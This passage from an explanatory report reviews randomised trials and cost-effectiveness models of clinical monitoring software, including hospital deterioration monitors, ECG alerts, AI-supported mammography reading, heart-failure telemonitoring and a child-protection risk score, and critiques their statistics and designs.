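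A current example is VITAL-MD, the randomised trial of the Korean monitor DeepCARS, described in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Four hospitals switched in random order between April 2025 and March 2026. The protocol divides the year into five periods of 2.4 months. The main analysis excludes patients admitted in the seven days around each switch and patients whose stay spans both phases. The first results should appear in 2027.

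VITAL-MD tests the software while changing as little else as possible. Unlike Kaiser, the Korean hospitals add no staff. When a patient crosses the alert threshold, the existing rapid response team reviews the case and recommends that the treating staff reassess the patient, but nobody has to act. Each hospital set its threshold so that the number of alerts would match its response team's existing workload.

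The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients who cross the threshold at least once. During the usual-care periods the software calculates scores that clinicians can't see, so the researchers can identify the same kind of patient in both phases. A patient's first crossing comes before any alert about that patient, so alerts can affect who enters the analysis only by changing how often staff measure vital signs. As a check, the researchers will also analyse all admissions.

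The sample size is based on optimistic assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that 6.7% of high-risk patients have an arrest under usual care and that the monitor lowers this to 4.0%. With 350 patients per hospital and period and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01, they calculate that the trial needs 7,002 high-risk patients out of nearly 73,000 admissions. But in the earlier, non-randomised study of DeepCARS, Park and colleagues found arrests in only 2.07% of flagged patients who got no response. If that rate is more accurate, detecting the same 40% reduction would take more than three times as many patients.

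Do-not-resuscitate orders could also distort the result. The protocol counts an arrest only if it requires resuscitation, and it lists recommending a do-not-resuscitate order as a possible response to an alert. If alerts lead to more of these orders, recorded arrests will fall even if nobody lives longer. Researchers could detect this by comparing deaths in hospital, a secondary outcome, although the trial may be too small to measure them precisely.

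### CONCERN

CONCERN, a monitor developed at Columbia University and Mass General Brigham, analyses nurses' charting. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who measures vital signs every two hours when ward policy is every six, or who withholds a heart drug because the patient's pulse is lower than usual. The software treats such patterns as signs that the nurse is worried. Earlier sections described how a model can be given undeserved credit for repeating what staff already suspect. CONCERN is designed to pass on nurses' suspicions, because doctors often don't know that a nurse is worried.

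Every hour the software gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and prescribers see when they log in. Clicking the icon shows the reasons for the score. The icon does not interrupt anyone, no particular person has to review it, and the hospitals did not change their rules for escalating care.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) is the preprint of a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. The trial randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals, half of them to use CONCERN. It ran for a year in each of the two hospital groups, between October 2020 and October 2022. The table shows which event happened first in each hospital stay. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event occurred at a lower rate with CONCERN.

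| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) |

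The average stay was also shorter, at 6.6 days compared with 7.2. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reported that the tool reduced the risk of death by over 35%.

The 35% covers only hospital deaths that did not follow another event in the table. The table's five rows add up to exactly the number of stays in each group, so each stay appears only once. A patient who went to intensive care and died there apparently counts as a transfer, and one who died after sepsis, by far the most common first event, apparently counts as a sepsis case.

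Suppose 100 patients die in each group of a trial. Under usual care, 60 die without an earlier event and 40 die after a transfer to intensive care. In the monitored group, monitoring leads staff to transfer 20 more of the patients who die. Deaths as a first event fall by a third, from 60 to 40, even though the total number of deaths is the same.

This probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN wards would have had about 314 deaths as a first event and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 extra patients died, their deaths would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. But the size of the effect on all deaths remains uncertain until someone counts every death, including those that followed another event.

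Other features of the trial could also have affected the number of deaths:

- The researchers excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the events. If the icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would drop out of the CONCERN group.
- Chance put 12 intensive care units in the usual-care group and only nine in the other, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both.
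- The researchers had planned to compare each ward with its own earlier record. They dropped this because so many patients moved between wards, and with it went a check on whether the CONCERN wards already had fewer deaths before the trial.

The confidence intervals also look too narrow for a trial that randomised wards. Rossetti and colleagues state that their analyses accounted for clustering, but the interval for deaths almost exactly matches a simple calculation that treats all 446 deaths as independent. With about 820 stays per ward and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.005, the interval would run from roughly 0.42 to 0.99, so the result would barely be significant. The true correlation may be smaller, as it often is for rare outcomes, but the published interval is plausible only if wards differed very little.

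Rossetti and colleagues attribute the rise in intensive care transfers to earlier rescue, citing research in which patients did better when they reached intensive care sooner. The fall in deaths and the shorter stays fit this explanation. Another plausible explanation is that the icon led staff to transfer patients who would have recovered on the ward. Such transfers use scarce beds and expose patients to invasive treatment.

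We could better judge whether the extra patients were rescued earlier or transferred unnecessarily if we knew whether they needed treatment that only intensive care can give, and whether fewer patients died in total. Knowing that they were less ill when transferred would not settle the question, because that is true in both cases. Until the better evidence exists, earlier rescue is the more likely explanation for at least some of the transfers, but a hospital that adopts CONCERN should plan for more demand on intensive care.

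It is also unclear how well the result would transfer to other hospitals. The developers built the model on 217,166 past stays from the same two hospital groups, so the training data reflected how nurses there chart. A hospital where nurses chart differently would need to test the model first.

### Risk displays in Virginia

CoMET, a monitor from the University of Virginia, uses continuous heart monitoring, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of several kinds of emergency. In *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) planned to test CoMET on one 85-bed heart floor. They divided the rooms into 14 clusters and, every two months, randomly reassigned each cluster to have the risk score shown or hidden. Because each room would spend time in both groups, lasting differences between rooms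 should largely cancel out.

Where the display was on, screens showed the score and updated it every 15 minutes. Research coordinators also brought it up on ward rounds. If the score rose by two or more units within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor or nurse practitioner, but no response was mandatory. An average nurse would see one such rise every three shifts, so alert fatigue was unlikely to be a serious problem.

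The main outcome was the number of hours without serious deterioration in the first 21 days, up to 504. A patient who had an emergency transfer to intensive care in hour 26 would score 25, and one who died would score zero. A patient who went home early without an event would score 504.

The results appeared in February 2026 in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues say the trial showed no improvement in patient outcomes, and point out that CoMET was a passive display.

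Passivity can't be the whole explanation, because CONCERN's icon was passive too, and so was an earlier display from the Virginia group that showed risk scores based on heart rate for premature babies. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that in a randomised trial of more than 3,000 of these babies, mortality was about 20% lower with the display. The babies faced mainly one danger, sepsis, and staff had a standard response to it. On an adult heart ward, a rising score could mean bleeding, infection, failing lungs or no problem at all, and staff first had to find out which.

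The design may also have hidden a benefit, because the same staff cared for patients with and without a visible score and could have used what they learned from it to help both groups. Keim-Malpass and colleagues expected to lose 11% of patients from the main analysis because those patients would change rooms or be in a room when its assignment switched. Losing them reduces the trial's power, and can bias the result if the patients who move are sicker than the rest.

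The choice of outcome also matters. As in the Stanford study, an emergency transfer to intensive care counts as a failure here even if it saves the patient, and an earlier transfer leaves fewer event-free hours than a later one. In the CONCERN trial, deaths as a first event were 42% less common in the raw figures, but deaths, arrests and transfers combined were only 11% less common.

### Alerts from electrocardiograms

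*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of software that read hospital patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and estimated each patient's risk of dying. When the risk was high, the software sent the physician a report and a warning message. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died.

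This was the only randomised trial in Taj and colleagues' review with mortality as its main outcome. The reduction came mostly from patients whom the software rated as high-risk. Only those patients triggered warnings, so an effect should appear among them, and this pattern makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups.

The estimate is still imprecise. With about 8,000 patients per group, the difference of 0.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points. By the formula above, a trial of this size had only about a 62% chance of detecting such a difference. Significant results from trials with low power tend to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The trial could also have underestimated the benefit, if physicians treated patients in both groups and learned from the warnings.

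A similar trial found no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software for detecting hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. About 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan of the heart that is the usual next step, so the software apparently did not change how often doctors ordered one. Mortality was 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it. The hazard ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.17, so a modest benefit remains possible, though there is little reason to expect one if doctors did not act differently.

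### Fetal heart traces in labour

*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour* (INFANT Collaborative Group, 2017) reports INFANT, one of the largest trials of monitoring software, which randomised about 47,000 women on maternity wards in Britain and Ireland. During labour, midwives and doctors watch a trace of the baby's heart rate for signs that the baby is short of oxygen, and they can speed up the birth if they see any. Staff read the trace alone in one group, while in the other, software also analysed it and raised colour-coded alerts when it looked abnormal.

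Poor outcomes for the baby, such as death or signs of brain injury, occurred in 0.7% of births in both groups (172 cases with the software and 171 without). The 95% confidence interval ran from an 18% reduction in risk to a 25% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely.

In INFANT, unlike on a general ward, staff were already watching the signal that the software read, so it could help only where they had overlooked or misread something and could still act in time. Midwives may also have cared for women in both groups and learned from the alerts, but that learning would have to be very effective to hide a large benefit completely.

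### Why care improves more often than survival

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised advice. Eight found an improvement in at least one process measure, such as earlier recognition of deterioration or closer adherence to protocols, but only two found lower mortality. Taj and colleagues found a similar pattern outside intensive care.

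Part of the gap is statistical. A trial needs about 385 patients per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of patients who get antibiotics within an hour, but 12,150 to detect the fall in deaths described above. Many trials are large enough to detect the change in treatment but far too small to detect the change in deaths. Trials also tend to measure several processes, and the review counted a trial as showing improvement if any of them improved. A useless system tested on five unrelated measures has a 12% chance of showing a significant improvement in at least one. Eight out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though chance alone is very unlikely to produce it.

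A real improvement in care may also prevent few deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags half of the patients who would otherwise die, that staff treat 40% of those sooner because of the flag, and that earlier treatment saves one in five of them. Deaths would fall by 4%, from 4.3% of patients to about 4.1%. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients per group to detect this, twice as many as all ten trials in the review enrolled together. A hospital might still want such a monitor if it were cheap.

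Alternatively, the monitor may add little to what staff already notice. This is especially plausible in intensive care, where nurses watch a few patients closely and alarms already cover the main vital signs. It also fits the result of INFANT, a trial so large that low power is an unlikely explanation.

Faster care may not help the extra patients who receive it. A sepsis alert can lead to earlier antibiotics for patients who have no infection, who gain nothing from them. A trial could then show better adherence to the protocol but no change in survival.

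These explanations call for different remedies. If the trials are too small, researchers need to run larger ones or pool their data. If staff already notice most of the danger, hospitals should use monitors where staff check patients less often, such as on general wards at night. If the problem is how staff respond to alerts, a more accurate monitor will not help.

We can't tell from the trials so far which explanation matters most, because they differ in the monitor, the patients and the response. There are hints that the response matters. In a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis that Taj and colleagues describe, the software flagged the patient and automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend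 as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy. A direct test would need to use the same monitor in both groups and randomise the response.

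## Randomised trials that change how human review is organised

In most of the hospital trials above, researchers added a monitor and left staff to respond much as before. Trials in breast screening, heart failure care and child protection also provide evidence about human review: how many people check each case, when they check it, and what they know when they decide.

### One radiologist or two

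In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but more than 99% of the women have no cancer, so nearly all second readings find nothing. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it rated as high risk. The radiologists could also use the software's output to help spot cancers.

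*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% cut, close to the 44% the trial recorded.

A single reader may miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore used interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting them reveals many misses that an audit of flagged cases would not find. Some interval cancers were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed, so even perfect readers would not bring the number to zero.

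The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

### How to read a non-inferiority result

A conventional trial tests whether a new method is better. If it finds no significant difference, the methods may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least a margin set in advance, and tests whether the data rule this out. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the new method would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio was below 1.20. The interval's upper limit was 1.18, so the method narrowly passed.

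The table sets MASAI beside three invented trials of other sizes.

| Trial | Ratio of interval cancer rates (95% confidence interval) | Rules out being 20% worse? | Compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Yes | No difference shown |
| A quarter of the size | 0.88 (0.48 to 1.60) | No | No difference shown |
| Eight times the size | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.98) | Yes | Better |
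| Twenty times the size | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.18) | Yes | Worse |

In the last row, the new method passes although it is clearly worse than double reading, because the researchers decided in advance to tolerate a loss of that size. Choosing the margin therefore means judging how large a loss the saved work justifies. In MASAI, 20% more interval cancers would mean about one extra case per 2,800 women screened, in exchange for about 2,500 fewer readings. A health service could reasonably decide that the fewer readings don't justify the extra cases and ask for a narrower margin, which would require a larger trial.

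Margins can also compound across trials. If a later product passes a trial against AI-supported reading with the same 20% margin, it could in principle be up to 44% worse than the original double reading (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Keeping double reading as the comparison in later trials would prevent this.

Many reports said that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed in the years after screening, by 12%, but the MASAI trial did not establish this. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both attribute the reduction to the method. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large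 about 41% of the time. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, also reports the 12% as a finding, but quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

### More cancers found, with fewer readings

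Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported reading and 73.8% with double reading, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading detected 5.0.

Whether the gain in sensitivity is stronger evidence of benefit than the fall in interval cancers depends on what kind of cancers the extra ones were. The figures fit the usual definition of sensitivity in screening, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening round, or might never have caused harm. Even if all the extra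 cancers were harmless and the number of interval cancers had not changed, sensitivity would have risen from 74% to 78%.

There is some evidence that the extra cancers mattered. The expert panel sees a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are still confined to where they began and are more likely to be harmless. But some small invasive tumours also grow very slowly. The published results cover only one screening round. The next round would help to settle the question, because if the software found dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear in that group later.

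The reduction in readings doesn't depend on this question. A screening programme could halve its readings by dropping the second reader, so a lower workload is only worth having if the programme can show that women are no worse off. Once it has shown this, workload can be the main reason to adopt a method. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and the trial's lead author says in AJMC (2026) that relieving them could free them for other clinical work and might shorten waiting times. In the INFANT trial of fetal heart monitoring, harms were also about equal in the two groups, but staff used the software in addition to their existing work, so a similar finding counted against the software.

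However, the 44% refers to readings, not hours. A radiologist may take more or less time over a mammogram when the software has assessed it, and recalling women for further tests also takes time. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. That is about two more recalls and roughly 900 fewer readings per 1,000 women. The interim analysis also served as an early safety check. Cancer detection would probably have dropped if single readers were missing many tumours, but it had not.

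MASAI tested one AI product on one manufacturer's mammography machines in Sweden. An outside radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. Experience could matter because less experienced readers were much easier to mislead in the planted-error experiments, and under this system most mammograms have no second reader to correct a mistake.

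ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists and found that cancer detection was not inferior. AI-STREAM, in South Korea, gave software to radiologists who already worked alone, and detection rose by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of these two studies and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. A programme planning to remove a radiologist therefore needs evidence from a study that tested this change.

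### Who watches patients at home

In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid can build up over days before a patient needs to go to hospital. In telemonitoring programmes, patients report their symptoms, weight and other measurements so that staff can intervene earlier. The main trials sorted these data with fixed rules rather than AI, but they differed in who read the data and how soon.

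In Tele-HF, 1,653 recently hospitalised American patients phoned an automated system every day and reported their symptoms and weight. Site coordinators reviewed the answers on weekdays, according to an interview with the trial's first author in CardioExchange (2010). A warning sign reported on a Saturday would usually have waited until Monday. Kim and colleagues, who built the Sentinel agent for the same kind of work, report that the average patient generated 35 alerts requiring contact over six months, and that there was no set procedure for responding to a signal.

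Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) describe BEAT-HF, a trial at six Californian medical centres, in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*. Every day, patients sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms to a central team of registered nurses. When a reading crossed a preset threshold, a nurse called the patient to find out why. The nurses also coached patients by telephone.

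In the German trial TIM-HF2, patients sent daily measurements, including an electrocardiogram and blood oxygen, to a telemedical centre that was open day and night. *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* explains that physicians and heart failure nurses reviewed every patient's data, and that a rule-based program only set the order. If the program overlooked a warning sign, staff would therefore still see the data, but later.

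| Trial | Who reviewed the data | Result with monitoring and with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Site coordinators, on weekdays | Readmitted or dead within 180 days: 52.3% and 51.5% |
| BEAT-HF | A central team of nurses | Readmitted within 180 days: 50.8% and 49.2% |
| TIM-HF2 | Physicians and nurses, at a centre open day and night | Deaths per 100 patient-years: 7.9 and 11.3 |

*Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* gives the BEAT-HF figures. TIM-HF2's main outcome was the time lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (2018) reports that patients lost 17.8 days a year with monitoring and 24.2 with usual care, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.046). The death rate was 30% lower with monitoring (confidence interval 4%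 to 50%).

Kim and colleagues write that TIM-HF2 proved that monitoring with physicians on duty day and night saves lives. The trial supports that claim for the programme as a whole, but it does not show that the staffing made the difference. Testing that would have required giving both groups the same monitoring with different staffing.

An earlier German trial, TIM-HF, makes the staffing explanation less convincing. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) describes the same core arrangement in both trials, a centre where heart failure specialists and nurses worked around the clock. Yet TIM-HF found no benefit. *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* gives the odds ratio for death among its 710 patients as 0.99. The researchers then looked for the kind of patient who might benefit and used what they found to select patients for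 TIM-HF2. They required a hospital stay for heart failure within the past 12 months, instead of the 24 allowed in TIM-HF, and excluded people with major depression. The choice of patients could therefore explain TIM-HF2's better result.

Chance could also explain why TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 had different results. TIM-HF's confidence interval for death ran from 0.65 to 1.48, which includes the effect found in TIM-HF2. A rough comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the trials may not disagree.

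Several other differences separate TIM-HF2 from the American trials:

- According to *Telemedicine improves outcomes in heart failure*, 97% of its patients complied with the daily transfer of data. In BEAT-HF, only about half sent readings on more than half of the days.
- Its nurses gave monthly lessons by telephone. But BEAT-HF also coached patients, so education alone is unlikely to explain the contrast.
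- It measured different outcomes. BEAT-HF's main outcome, like Stanford's, counts even a life-saving admission as a failure.

In the INH trial, also in Germany, specialised nurses monitored and taught patients by telephone, without automatic data transmission. Spethmann and colleagues report fewer deaths but a tendency towards more admissions, so the combined outcome of death or readmission showed no difference. The choice of outcome can therefore determine whether a trial shows a benefit. The trial also suggests that monitoring may reduce deaths without a centre that has physicians on duty at night.

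*Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure. More trials of whole programmes are unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because they too will differ in patients, equipment and staff. A trial could instead give all patients the same devices and randomise whether staff review the data only on weekdays or at all hours.

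### A risk score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, varied what the same reviewers saw. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports. For a random half of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's predicted risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The score was based on the family's past records, but not on the new allegation.

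The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Every report reached a team whatever its score, and workers were free to ignore the score. They consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records to measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury, 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The paper's abstract highlights this figure, but its p-value was 0.068, and the confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had specified only the six outcomes in advance, not the index. A simpler count of the same kinds of visit fell by 13% (p = 0.10). All six outcomes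 moved in the right direction, which is encouraging, but the evidence that access to the score reduced harm is still fragile and needs a second trial.

The score seems to have worked by changing which children teams chose to investigate. Teams did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators, who were not given the score, found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had it, compared with 6% when teams did not. Family structure and changes over time also came up more often in the meeting notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it.

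If so, neither the score's accuracy nor how often workers followed it would have predicted the benefit. Evaluators who only checked whether teams investigated more high-scoring children would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when the score was used. The groups compared were small, since the trial included only about 170 Black children.

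The same workers handled both groups, so what they learned in one group could have affected how they handled the other, as in hospital trials that randomise patients. Families reported again kept their original assignment, so they did not gradually move into the group with scores. Grimon and Mills found no sign that workers' learning reduced the difference between the groups, or that families without scores got less attention on days when many others had them. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out either effect.

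The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law requires investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the outcomes if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the actual outcome where the algorithm would have agreed with the workers. Where only the workers investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of benefits from a visit. Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that people and the algorithm together outperform either alone is therefore plausible but unproven.

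### Separating the monitor from the reviewers

A factorial trial randomises two things at once and can measure the effect of each. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether it needs an AI model, dedicated nurses like those at Kaiser Permanente, or both. It randomly assigns its wards to four groups. The figures are invented and show deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

| | Ward staff respond | Dedicated nurses respond |
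|---|---|---|
| Simple score such as NEWS | 50 | 46 |
| AI model | 49 | 41 |

A trial that compared only two groups, ward staff using the simple score and dedicated nurses using the AI model, would find nine fewer deaths per 1,000 in the second group, and a seller might credit them all to the AI. The full table shows that the AI model prevents five deaths per 1,000 when dedicated nurses respond but only one when ward staff do, so a hospital that bought only the software would gain very little. The nurses prevent four deaths per 1,000 with the simple score and eight with the AI model.

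The interaction is the difference between the AI's two effects, here four deaths per 1,000. It measures how much the AI's benefit depends on the people who respond. If there were no interaction, the trial could test both the AI and the nurses with the same patients for little more than the cost of testing one. When there is an interaction, the AI's average effect (three deaths) is misleading because it applies to neither kind of ward.

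Several details determine whether such a trial is fair:

1. Both scores run silently on all the wards, and the researchers count the same kind of patient in all four groups, whichever score the staff see.
2. The thresholds are set so that both scores produce the same number of flags. Otherwise an apparent advantage of the AI might come from giving staff more or fewer patients to check.
3. Flags look the same whichever score produced them, so that nurses don't trust one more because it carries the label "AI".
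4. Dedicated nurses follow the same procedures with both scores.

The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. If the trial could randomise individual patients, about 39,000 would give it an 80% chance of detecting the nurses' average effect, a difference of six deaths per 1,000. Detecting the interaction would take about 350,000, and randomising wards instead would raise both numbers. A smaller trial could measure the interaction in a process outcome, such as the time from a flag to treatment, and leave the effect on deaths to a larger study.

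The same design would answer questions that the existing trials leave open. MASAI used the software both to choose the number of readers and to help them find cancers. A screening programme could randomise these uses separately and learn which one accounts for the additional cancers found. A heart failure programme could combine two ways of sorting patients' data with two staffing schedules. In child protection, Grimon and Mills saw signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but the agency had not assigned team size at random. Randomising both team size and access to the score would test this without leaving any decision to the algorithm alone.

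## Studies of cost-effectiveness

A monitor that prevents harm can still be a poor purchase, because the same money and staff might do more for patients elsewhere. Economic studies weigh the costs against the benefits. Most use a model, a set of equations that combines figures from different sources. If a figure that strongly affects the result is unreliable, the result is unreliable too.

### Cost per QALY and net benefit

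Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the price of each extra QALY:

incremental cost-effectiveness ratio = (cost with the monitor − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the monitor − QALYs without it)

A buyer compares this price with the most it is willing to pay for a QALY. Net benefit uses the same figures but puts a value on a QALY from the start:

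net benefit = (extra QALYs × value of one QALY) − extra cost

A monitor is worth buying if its net benefit is above zero. Net benefit is easier to interpret than the cost-effectiveness ratio when the ratio is negative. A ratio of −$5,000 could describe a monitor that saves money and improves health, or one that costs more and does harm. The net benefit is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Economists call an option "dominant" if it is both cheaper and better for patients.

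### Which costs to count

A full account of a monitor includes:

- software, whether the hospital pays a licence or a fee per patient
- integration, which means connecting the software to patient records and training staff
- reviewers' time
- needless actions, such as tests and transfers that follow a false flag
- treatment of true cases, less the cost of any later care that it makes unnecessary
- upkeep, including updates, new thresholds and regular checks of accuracy.

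Some monitors save reviewers time, as the software in the MASAI breast-screening trial did. This saves money only if the organisation then pays for fewer hours, for example by ending overtime, cancelling an agency contract or leaving a vacant post unfilled. If salaried radiologists read fewer mammograms but work the same hours, the payroll stays the same, and the benefit is whatever they do with the free time, such as shortening a waiting list. For each hour saved, an analyst can count the wages saved or the value of the new work, but not both, because that would count the hour twice. Saving many nurses a few minutes per shift may neither lower the wage bill nor lead to any new work.

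Time that existing nurses spend on flags likewise belongs among the costs, even if the hospital pays no extra wages.

### The invented ward with costs added

The invented example from the first section covered 10,000 patient-days, about a year on a ward with 27 beds. Reviewers spent 96 hours on 575 flags and upheld about 121, and the resulting actions prevented 7.2 harms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an hour of review costs $60, the software costs $20,000 including integration and upkeep, and each action costs $300.

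| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Review of 575 flags | $5,750 |
| Software | $20,000 |
| About 121 actions | $36,450 |
| Total | $62,200 |

If each averted harm gains the patient two QALYs, patients on the ward gain 14.4 QALYs in total, at about $4,300 per QALY. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
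| None | $62,200 | 14.4 | $4,300 |
| A flag takes 20 minutes to review instead of ten | $67,950 | 14.4 | $4,700 |
| The software costs twice as much | $82,200 | 14.4 | $5,700 |
| Specificity is 99% instead of 95% | $46,400 | 14.4 | $3,200 |
| An averted harm gains one QALY instead of two | $62,200 | 7.2 | $8,600 |
| Action prevents harm one time in 100 instead of one in ten | $62,200 | 1.44 | $43,000 |

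For a hospital that values a QALY at $50,000, the net benefit is about $658,000 in the first row and under $10,000 in the last. The result therefore depends on the least certain estimate, which is how often action prevents harm. A hospital can time its reviewers in a week and read the software's price in the contract, but only a study that compares outcomes can show whether action prevents harm one time in ten or one in 100.

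When the benefit is small, minor details can change the result. If nurses on ordinary rounds would have caught half of the true cases in time, the last row's figure doubles to about $86,000. If a patient loses 0.01 QALY, or about four days in full health, from each of the 50 needless actions, the total loss is 0.5 QALY. That loss is trivial compared with a benefit of 14.4 QALYs, but it is about a third of a benefit of 1.44 QALYs and raises the cost per QALY to about $66,000.

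The example also leaves out the money saved on treatment when a harm is averted. If each averted harm saved $10,000 in intensive care, the original monitor would save $72,000, more than its total cost.

### Heart failure alerts from implanted devices

Avoided hospital care accounts for nearly all of the benefit in a British assessment of algorithms that monitor heart failure. The algorithms combine data from pacemakers and other implanted heart devices, such as heart rate, activity and signs of fluid in the chest, and alert staff when a patient's heart failure seems to be getting worse. *Algorithm-based remote monitoring of heart failure risk data* (Kenny, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) assessed four of these algorithms for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use.

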